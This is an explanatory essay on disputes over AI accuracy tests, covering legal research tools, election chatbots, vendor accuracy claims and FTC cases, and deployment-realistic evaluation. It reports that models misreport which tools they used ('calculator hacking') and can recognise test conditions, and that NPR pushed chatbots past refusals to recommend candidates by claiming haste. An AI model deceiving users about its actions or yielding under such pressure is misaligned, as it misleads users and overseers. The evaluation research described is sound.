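Ask Practical Law AI searches a library of guides, checklists and templates written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who manages the product, objected that it was not built for researching cases and statutes and that it is designed to decline questions its library does not cover. She named Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research as the best product for such a study and was "confident the results will be positive".

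The researchers had already asked for that product. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that they said Thomson Reuters had denied them access several times. Colbert says the company provided access in the days before publication, after seeing an advance copy. These accounts can both be true, in which case Thomson Reuters was right that the test had used the wrong product, but was largely responsible for the mistake.

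Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May and posted the new version of their paper on 30 May. They had registered the questions publicly in March, so they could not have chosen them to make Westlaw's tool fail. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, excludes incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
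|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

The right product gave more than twice as many accurate answers as the wrong one, but also about twice as many hallucinations. It answered many questions that Ask Practical Law AI had declined or left without a source, and got a large share of them wrong. When the two tools gave a complete answer, they were about equally unreliable. The 3-point difference between them could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

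Thomson Reuters' objection therefore explains the refusals but not the false answers. Ask Practical Law AI was meant to summarise articles in its own library, but it also made mistakes about those. It applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022, and cited three Practical Law articles in support. All three discuss the reversal, and one has "Overturning of *Roe v. Wade*" in its title.

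The Westlaw tool usually had suitable documents too. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations and poor retrieval to only 20%. One answer included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do.

Part of Westlaw's problem was the length of its answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement spoiled the whole answer. If errors were equally frequent per word in both tools, answers of Westlaw's length would raise Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate from 17% to

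1 − 0.83^(350/219) ≈ 26%.

By this rough estimate, answer length accounts for about half of the gap between the two tools. Thomson Reuters could shorten the answers without changing the model, but the rest of the gap would remain.

### From the wrong product to the wrong questions

After the retest, Thomson Reuters objected to the study's questions instead. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, as saying that internal testing had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it".

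Magesh and colleagues concede part of this. They made the questions hard on purpose and do not offer their figures as an estimate of how often the tools go wrong in ordinary use. They wanted to test the advertised claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, and hard questions can do that. They add that only the companies know what lawyers ask the tools.

However, the trick questions raised the scores, because accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise. Even if every incomplete answer counted as accurate, the Westlaw tool would score only 67% on Stanford's questions. To reach 90% in its internal testing, Thomson Reuters must have used easier questions, overlooked errors that Stanford counted, or both. Outside graders could find out which by applying Stanford's rules to the tool's answers to a random sample of customers' questions. Until someone does this, the internal figure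 is weak evidence.

The comparison with GPT-4, the general model that the Westlaw tool appears to use, has a different weakness. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). But the researchers used it through the developer interface, gave it no documents to search, and told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". That instruction was meant to produce firm answers like those of the legal tools, but it probably also made "I don't know" answers less likely. A lawyer using ChatGPT might have received more cautious answers.

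All of these figures describe products from spring 2024, so they are not current error rates. Magesh and colleagues saw the tools' answers change even during the study, especially those of Lexis+ AI. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the researchers tested older versions. Newer models probably make fewer errors. In an earlier study of general models on legal questions, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 69% of the time and GPT-4 58%, but the difference between two old models is weak evidence of how reliable a legal tool is in late 2026.

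### Seven chatbots before the midterms

The second dispute concerns questions with much clearer answers, such as when voter registration closes. On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, by McQue (2026). It reported on a test that Dewey Square Group was running for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The test covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

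Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. For one congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

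If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged an error rate of about 7%. Chatbots of the time could evidently answer most of the questions, so Claude's errors can't be explained by the questions being impossible.

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman responded that the testers had done part of the research through an API, which developers use to connect their software to Claude, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar.

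The objection applies only to Claude. Microsoft did not dispute Copilot's result on these grounds, and said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Excluding Claude would lower the overall error rate from 13.9% to about 11%, again assuming equal numbers of questions.

### What the developer interface leaves out

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes three things that Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, adds to the model. The system prompt tells Claude to be politically neutral. Web search lets Claude look up facts that are more recent than its training data. When someone asks about registration, polling places or election dates, a banner sends them to TurboVote, a voter information service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. A developer who uses the API writes the system prompt, decides whether to turn on search, and builds whatever the user sees.

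Neither an instruction to be neutral nor the banner corrects a wrong deadline, but the banner gives the voter a better source beside it. A grader who reads only the text would miss this benefit, so two sets of answers could be "comparable" even though the app protected voters better.

Search matters most for accuracy. Without it, the model has to recall the deadline from its training data, which may contain only the rules for an earlier election. If the testers left search off in the API, Anthropic has a strong objection to those runs. But if the answers on the web were as bad, a lack of search explains few of the errors. Anthropic had found that its models of April 2026 searched 92% to 95% of the time when asked about the midterms. At that rate, at most 8% of the answers would have come without a search, yet a third were wrong or outdated. In most of those cases, Claude would have searched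 and still given a bad answer, perhaps because it found an old page. Anthropic could not have seen this in its figures, which measured only how often Claude searched.

Anthropic was also changing the product during the test. On 15 October, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would draw on Democracy Works' data about voting. ChatGPT was due to display the same nonprofit's information that fall, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. An October average may therefore mix answers from before and after a change and overstate how often Claude was wrong on election day.

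Meta had objected to API testing in stronger terms two years earlier. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, election officials and AI experts rated 130 answers that five models gave through APIs in January 2024, and found 51% inaccurate. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI chatbot, not the Llama 2 model that Proof News had tested. Meta put the same questions to Meta AI and reported that most replies directed people to official sources.

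This was the right kind of check, but Meta changed what it was measuring, since a reply can link to a state's election office and still give the wrong deadline. Llama 2's results were still useful because other companies built chatbots on the model, including Perplexity Labs and Poe. Anyone who asked one of them about voting would have received Llama 2's answers without Meta AI's safeguards. An API test gives a reasonable idea of what those users might see, though each developer can add its own instructions and search.

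### Prompts that push for a recommendation

NPR also ran a test, and again a company objected to the questions. Reporters posed as three New York voters (a liberal, a conservative and an independent) and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the voter was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates.

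OpenAI replied that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This is true, but it matters less here than it did for the legal tools, because NPR was testing whether a refusal holds under mild pressure. An ordinary user might well tell a chatbot that they are in a hurry.

Anthropic reported that in one week in September, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for whom or what to vote for. The share is small because it is measured against all conversations, including those about code and cooking. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of conversations were about elections or voting, so about one in fifty of those included such a request.

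The share of election conversations then rose about tenfold, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that it was above 5% on election day. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races. NPR's test included races for comptroller and state assembly, which few voters follow closely, so its questions resembled real use more than the September figure suggests.

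### How to check a "wrong product" reply

Thomson Reuters' first objection was good in that it could be proved wrong. Colbert named a product and predicted that it would do well, and the company then let the researchers run the same questions on it. Aciman's statement that some safeguards "may not have been active" is harder to refute, because Aciman did not specify which safeguards would have corrected which answers.

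The nonprofit's comparison was the right response to Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports only that the answers were comparable, with no number of questions and no error rate for either interface. A small comparison could easily miss a real difference. Suppose Claude is wrong 33% of the time through the API and 20% of the time on the web. With 50 different questions on each, the standard error of the difference is

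√(0.33 × 0.67 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points. The true difference of 13 points is less than one and a half times that, so the results could well look alike.

A matched run is more sensitive because it uses the same questions on both interfaces. Questions that Claude gets right on both, or wrong on both, do not help distinguish the interfaces. Suppose Claude gets 12 of 100 questions right on one interface and wrong on the other, and in 10 of those the API answer is the wrong one. If the interfaces were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The graders should not know which interface produced an answer, and the testers should record whether Claude searched and whether the banner appeared.

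They should also run both interfaces in the same week. States United's *AI and Elections* tested how the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI answered voters' questions, which avoids the objection to APIs. But around 2 February 2026, during the study, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, especially for questions about elections. Developers can often request a dated version of a model through an API, as the Stanford researchers did with GPT-4. Users of a consumer product get whichever version the company offers that day, so a company that says its product would have done better should let testers try it before it changes.

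## Advertised reliability and what users expect

Companies have answered bad test results by saying that the testers should have used a different product, setting or kind of question. This reply is harder to accept when the company's advertising led people to the use that failed. For example, a lawyer who relies on a citation from a tool sold for finding citations is not misusing it.

Advertising matters for deciding who is responsible for a failure, but it doesn't establish what a model can do. If a company advertises its product for a task but configures it badly for that task, the company is to blame for the failure, which may have nothing to do with the model's limits.

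### Three claims and their fine print

LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The word "linked" limited the promise, but most buyers would probably take it to mean that the cited document supports the answer, not just that the link works. LexisNexis could defend the promise as literally correct, but it couldn't fairly blame a lawyer for relying on an answer because it came with a citation. Thomson Reuters had recommended its Westlaw tool for the test, so it had less of an excuse for that tool's results than for those of Ask Practical Law AI.

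OpenAI made broader claims for GPT-6 Astra on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The company credits the model with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work and tells customers they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence". The page's opening paragraphs give three benchmark scores, all 98% or higher, including the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, appears only in a table much further down, although a customer deciding what to delegate would learn more from it than from a score on puzzle games.

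The fine print says that each score is "the maximum at any effort" and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. A footnote discloses that Astra played ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness, but not that the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the next column came from a different one. Readers therefore had no warning against comparing the two scores directly, a mistake that much of the press made.

The slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" is vaguer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. ARC Prize, whose test supplied the famous score, said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as TNW reports. The slogan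 may raise users' expectations, but no customer could hold OpenAI to it because it doesn't specify any task that Astra will do.

Fortune's Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five scores after publication, TNW reports. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. That may be true, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI had not published the number of test items. If the two figures came from separate runs, chance could easily explain the difference with 100 items per run, but probably not with 1,000.

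The independent tester Artificial Analysis, meanwhile, measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its own knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. The two tests evidently count different things, and a user can't tell from either one how often an ordinary answer will be wrong.

OpenAI offered ChatGPT Health to the public with the notice that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew quotes it. The notice doesn't rule out asking whether to go to hospital tonight, because that is a request for neither a diagnosis nor a treatment, and it is an obvious question to ask a product that answers health questions. OpenAI also promotes its models' medical abilities. On the Astra page, it calls the model a major advance for health and lists its score on a version of HealthBench.

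When Mount Sinai reported missed emergencies, OpenAI mainly replied that real conversations unfold differently, not that triage was a misuse. This was the better defence, because researchers can test it, but it doesn't excuse a product that works only for people who know what to mention. Thomas Schenk, chief medical officer of the healthcare company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew that models have to allow for patients who don't know enough to write a good prompt, and should "err on the side of caution".

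### Three cases about unsupported claims

American consumer law also looks at what a buyer could reasonably expect. Christopher Mufarrige directs consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) explains that a false claim or an omission becomes a legal problem when it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC can also act against a performance claim if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, in which case the agency doesn't have to measure how badly the product works.

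The FTC used this approach against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer" for $36 every two months. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, quotes advertisements for "ironclad" demand letters and a service that could sue anyone at the press of a button. The website also displayed praise from a high-school student's opinion piece on the Los Angeles Times's site for young writers, making it appear to come from the newspaper itself.

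According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer. Employees had not checked the quality of the documents most of its legal features produced, and the company had hired no lawyers to check it. The service connected to ChatGPT, but DoNotPay had not trained any of its technology on a full and current collection of American law. A user suing over an assault could describe what had happened only in a short phrase. If the user added questions or concerns at the end, the chatbot replied with an irrelevant message about account settings and then produced a half-page letter.

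The fault lay in the chatbot, which collected almost none of the relevant facts, so we can learn little from this example about what the underlying model could have done with them. A lawyer given only one phrase about an assault couldn't write a good letter either. Blaming the subscribers would also be unfair, because the company had advertised the service as a substitute for legal knowledge.

DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence the FTC would consider sufficient. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

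Two advocacy groups had asked for more, including independent audits and disclaimers about inaccurate advice. The FTC declined in its replies, also titled *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025). It thought it was enough to require DoNotPay to have "competent and reliable evidence", judged by the standards of the relevant field, before making a claim. The company can therefore decide how to test its product, but must test it before advertising the result.

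Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as over 98% accurate across all types of text. The FTC alleged that the model behind the detector had been trained only for academic writing, whereas Workado's users submitted marketing content. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC cites tests in which the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

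Mufarrige called this no better than a coin flip, which is true if the detector was right on 53% of an even mixture of human and AI text. If the testers used only AI text, 53% is still far below 98%, but the coin-flip comparison depends on how often the detector mislabels human text. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never mislabeled human text would be right on 76.5% of an even mixture.

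It is also unclear who ran the tests. In April 2025, the FTC attributed the 53% to "independent testing", while Mufarrige later referred to internal testing. If the testing was internal, Workado advertised 98% despite having evidence against it.

Workado, the seller, made a mistake similar to the ones that critics attribute to testers. A good score on academic essays would not have justified a claim about blog posts. A customer who pasted in a blog post and got a wrong answer had used the detector as advertised. The failure does not show whether the same model could have learned to classify blog posts with suitable training.

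The FTC approved the final order in 2025. Workado must keep evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance. The agency's summary of the terms lists no payment.

In the third case, Pieces Technologies advertised a much smaller number, a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, for software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. When the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces (2024), the state reported that at least four major hospitals were using the product and that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate". The announcement gives no rate measured by the state.

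Showing with 95% confidence that a severe error occurs less than once in 100,000 summaries would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no such error. This estimate uses the approximation that, when no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of summaries checked. At five minutes each, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. This assumes that the advertised rate was per summary. If Pieces counted individual statements and each summary contained 20, the rate would allow a severe error in one summary in 5,000.

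Texas therefore had good reason to focus on definitions. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces paid no fine but must disclose what any accuracy measure means and how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers about the product's intended uses, known limitations and any misuses that make errors more likely. The agreement lasts five years. Pieces denies wrongdoing, maintains that its rate was accurate, and points out that the industry has no common way to classify such errors by severity. The lack of a common classification is a good reason to publish the definition and to be wary of a figure as exact as 1 in 100,000.

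Pieces would have struggled to blame doctors for trusting the summaries. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) quotes the agreement as stating that the company's products "are meant to be relied on by physicians". Pieces had also advertised that the software drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

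### Enforcement in 2026

More recent federal cases involve cruder deception. Air AI marketed its "conversational AI" as a replacement for human customer service staff, and the FTC alleged that buyers never earned the profits the company promised. The 2026 settlement bans the company and its owners from selling business opportunities. CFO Dive reports that it includes an $18 million judgment, but they will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

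*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes another case, involving a service called "Active Listening". Its sellers claimed that it targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists. Under the proposed orders, one company would pay $880,000 and two others $25,000 each. Testing an AI model would not help here, because the advertised ability did not exist.

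The FTC has also become more reluctant to hold companies responsible for what users do. In December 2025, it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews. It concluded that the tool was not unlawful merely because someone could use it for fraud. This leaves room for a defence based on actual misuse, in which the user chooses to deceive other people, but it does not help a company whose customers believed its claims about accuracy.

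In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI. As DiResta summarises it, a wrong answer is not unlawful in itself, but a company can deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are. The FTC would accept disclosures about a system's aims only if they were clear and prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so fine print would not be enough. If that standard also applied to accuracy claims, OpenAI's footnote about its harness would be a weak defence against a complaint that customers had misunderstood the comparison with Sol.

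The proposal is mainly about companies that steer their systems towards undisclosed aims, and its premise is disputed. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The objection is partly persuasive for a general chatbot, which people also use to write fiction or argue one side of a case, but it is weak when a user asks for a deadline, a dose or a citation.

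### How people judge AI answers

According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC supports its view that people trust AI by citing a developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without fact-checking them more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some outputs, such as birthday poems, don't need fact-checking. Experiments in which people estimate how likely an answer is to be right are more informative.

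*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments. Participants read a question with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's actual accuracy and with its internal confidence, which they derived from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

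When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the added length did not improve accuracy. The Westlaw tool's long answers had more room for errors and may also have looked more trustworthy, though lawyers may react differently from the study's participants.

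When the wording of the explanations matched the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from how the product presents answers. The models had useful information about their own uncertainty that their normal explanations left out.

People also have to decide which tasks to give a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants saw whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then judged whether that person or model would answer another correctly. They made about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks. Participants generalised in consistent ways that software could partly predict, but their expectations fit other people better than language models. A model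 may solve a hard algebra problem and still fail to add fractions, which a person who solved the same problem could almost certainly do.

A more capable model can therefore give its users worse results. Suppose people trust a model with the 50 easiest-looking tasks out of 100. Model A gets 90 of the 100 right, but 8 of its 10 failures are among the easy-looking tasks, so its users see 84% accuracy. Model B gets only 70 right but fails one easy-looking task, so its users see 98%. Vafa and colleagues found that where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

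People who judge a model by expectations that fit humans can trust it too little as well as too much. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, a wrong answer changed people's expectations more than a right one. Someone who sees a model fail at an easy task may stop using it for harder tasks that it does well.

### Whether advertising is the cause

Neither experiment tested advertising. People might overrate a fluent answer without having seen a launch page, because people who speak fluently often know what they are talking about. Experience doesn't always correct the error. After months of using AI on tasks that it had slowed down, the programmers in METR's first trial still believed it had saved them time.

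The closest test of marketing's effect is *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023). Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told each of 310 people that an AI mental health companion had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them talk to it. Those who expected a caring AI rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. What people are told about a system can thus change how they judge it. But the study varied claims about motives, not error rates, and higher ratings do not prove that people would follow more wrong advice.

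The evidence on warnings is better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect. These warnings appeared inside individual answers, so the study doesn't show that a permanent notice under the chat window would work as well.

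Researchers could test the effect of advertising by randomly assigning people to see Astra's launch page, the same page with its caveats at the top, or no page. Everyone would then use the same model on tasks where the researchers knew which of its answers were wrong. If people who had seen the original page accepted more wrong answers, the advertising would be part of the cause. Without such a test, it is reasonable to suspect that "unmatched accuracy" raises expectations, but by how much is unknown.

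### What companies can fairly be asked to disclose

Companies can correctly reply that nobody could list everything a general chatbot does badly. A very long list might not help users either. Mufarrige similarly argues that car buyers need to know the price but would only be confused by engine details. However, a company that advertises accuracy in a particular use can state what it tested, on whose questions and with which settings. The Texas agreement calls for roughly this from Pieces, and the same information would have exposed Workado's claim at once.

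Companies also display warnings, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes. A general warning gives some protection, but it doesn't help a user find the mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a user accepts them all. If a warning makes the user reject one answer in five at random, the user avoids 2 wrong answers on average but loses 18 right ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as losing a right one, which might be true in medicine but seldom would be for a dinner recipe.

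In the Oxford trial, participants left about half or more of the chatbots' correct suggestions out of their final answers, so they needed help telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicion of everything. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a company could provide some of that help by having its product express more doubt about answers that are more likely to be wrong.

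## How to test AI systems as they will be used

A company's account of how it tested a product helps customers only if the test resembled their own use. A deployment-realistic evaluation copies the tasks, users, product and settings of actual use. Which use to copy depends on the decision the result will inform. The evaluation's purpose shapes every later choice, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

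### Start from the decision

Suppose an AI system finds a certain kind of security flaw on 30% of its tries. An attacker who can check each result and makes ten independent tries would succeed 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% of the time. A small website's owner whose site has such a flaw, and who asks the system only once, would learn about it 30% of the time. To choose between this system and a rival, a company would also need the rival's results on the same tasks at a similar cost.

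| Decision | What to test | Help to allow | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this model help someone do serious harm? | The model, without safeguards that an attacker could get around | Expert prompts, tools, a large budget, many attempts | The best result, and whether it is still rising |
| Which product should we buy? | Each product, set up as its maker recommends | The same for all, within one cost limit | Average success and cost on the buyer's own tasks |
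| Is this product safe for the public? | The shipped product at its default settings | Only what ordinary users get | Typical and worst results, by group of users |

Testers can disagree about what would make the comparison in the buyer's row fair. The network's guide advises grading every model's outputs in the same way but not always using the same prompts, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. But if the buyer's staff will never tune a prompt, a product that needs tuning is worse for them.

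The consumer regulator needs more than an average success rate. A product that averages 90% could succeed 94% of the time for most people but only 50% of the time for the one user in ten who writes in a second language.

### Taking tasks from real work

The tester next has to find out what people use the system for. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* sorted the 100 most common tasks in a collection of over four million prompts to Claude into six overlapping kinds. Reviewing someone's work, such as checking the tone of a report, was the second most common at 58.9%. In 2025, the researchers found no major benchmark that tested it.

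OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks drawn from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and calls for a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's work with the professional's, without being told which is which. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model then, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

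GDPval also tested GPT-5 with different prompts. A general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. GPT-5 did worse when shorter requests left out details such as where to find the data. The main score therefore applies to work where the employer explains the whole job at the start. The tasks also exclude work that needs a company's own software or conversations with colleagues.

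A win rate doesn't tell a buyer how much time a model will save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time for review, H the time to do the job by hand and w the model's win rate. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have cost the professional an extra hour. Since M is small, a model has to win about 109/404 = 27% of the time to be worth trying at all.

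The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises bad work and leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

### Replaying real conversations

A company whose chatbot is already in use can build a test from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company samples ChatGPT conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it used. The share of replies that contain misbehaviour is a forecast of the rate after release, and OpenAI can later compare it with the real rate.

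The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only some kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast was right 92% of the time on those kinds, compared with 54% for the older test.

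The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced the source of their largest errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the software that runs ChatGPT. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The test software distorted the result even though OpenAI was working with its own model, product and users' messages.

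Building tests from real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones than to the rate for standard tests.

The method grades only one reply and checks for misbehaviour rather than whether the user got what they needed. It also uses messages that people wrote to an older model, and the image-making experiment showed that people change their prompts when the model changes. It is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

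Replaying an agent's run with an unreleased model could do damage, because the model might delete a file or send a message. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. Judges based on GPT-5.4 were given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, they mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only services, they did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

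The digital bank Nubank uses simulated customers to screen its AI service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes and that the screening has caught faulty tool calls. The simulation invents responses for tools that would change a customer's data, so it can't reveal delays or faults in the bank's own systems. Nubank still relies on results with real customers to decide what to deploy.

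### Defaults, good elicitation and one change at a time

A test's baseline runs should use the shipped product at its default settings, because only these runs can catch faults such as ChatGPT Health's missing crisis banner. A second set of runs should give the same system good prompts, suitable tools and a large enough budget, which the UK's AI Security Institute found can matter a great deal. The difference in results shows how much performance users lose because of the default setup. A failure that persists in the second set is better evidence of a limit in the model.

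Whoever improves the prompts must not see the questions that produce the final score. The network's guide suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In a small test, this split makes the final score imprecise. With 200 questions, about 50 would remain for scoring, and a 60% result would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. The guide calls these shares a rule of thumb, and a tester with few questions would do better to tune on a smaller share of them.

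Between arms, the tester should change one thing at a time. In the revised version of the Macquarie triage paper, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, make five recommendations for tests of consumer health AI:

1. Report how much the result depends on the wording of the message and the format of the answer, using matched arms with free text and with fixed options.
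2. Separate the instructions about how to answer from the medical case, so that each can vary alone.
3. Report how often the graders disagree and whether errors are too urgent or not urgent enough, as well as accuracy.
4. Treat cases with only symptoms and cases with measurements as different tests.
5. Let the model ask questions, and give it scripted answers, before scoring its advice.

These are good recommendations, and the first four take little effort. They leave out testing the actual product, which the Macquarie group couldn't do. The group did try a prompt meant to draw out the models' best performance, which told them to reason as a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. With this prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, compared with 86.7% in the best of the four main formats. That is a difference of two cases out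 of 60 in a single run, so it shows only that such a prompt is worth adding to an evaluation.

### When two remedies overlap

Even a well-controlled experiment may not show how much of a failure to blame on users. In a hypothetical example, testers measure how often people complete a task with an AI product.

| | Default setup | Better setup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 40% | 70% |
| Trained users | 55% | 75% |

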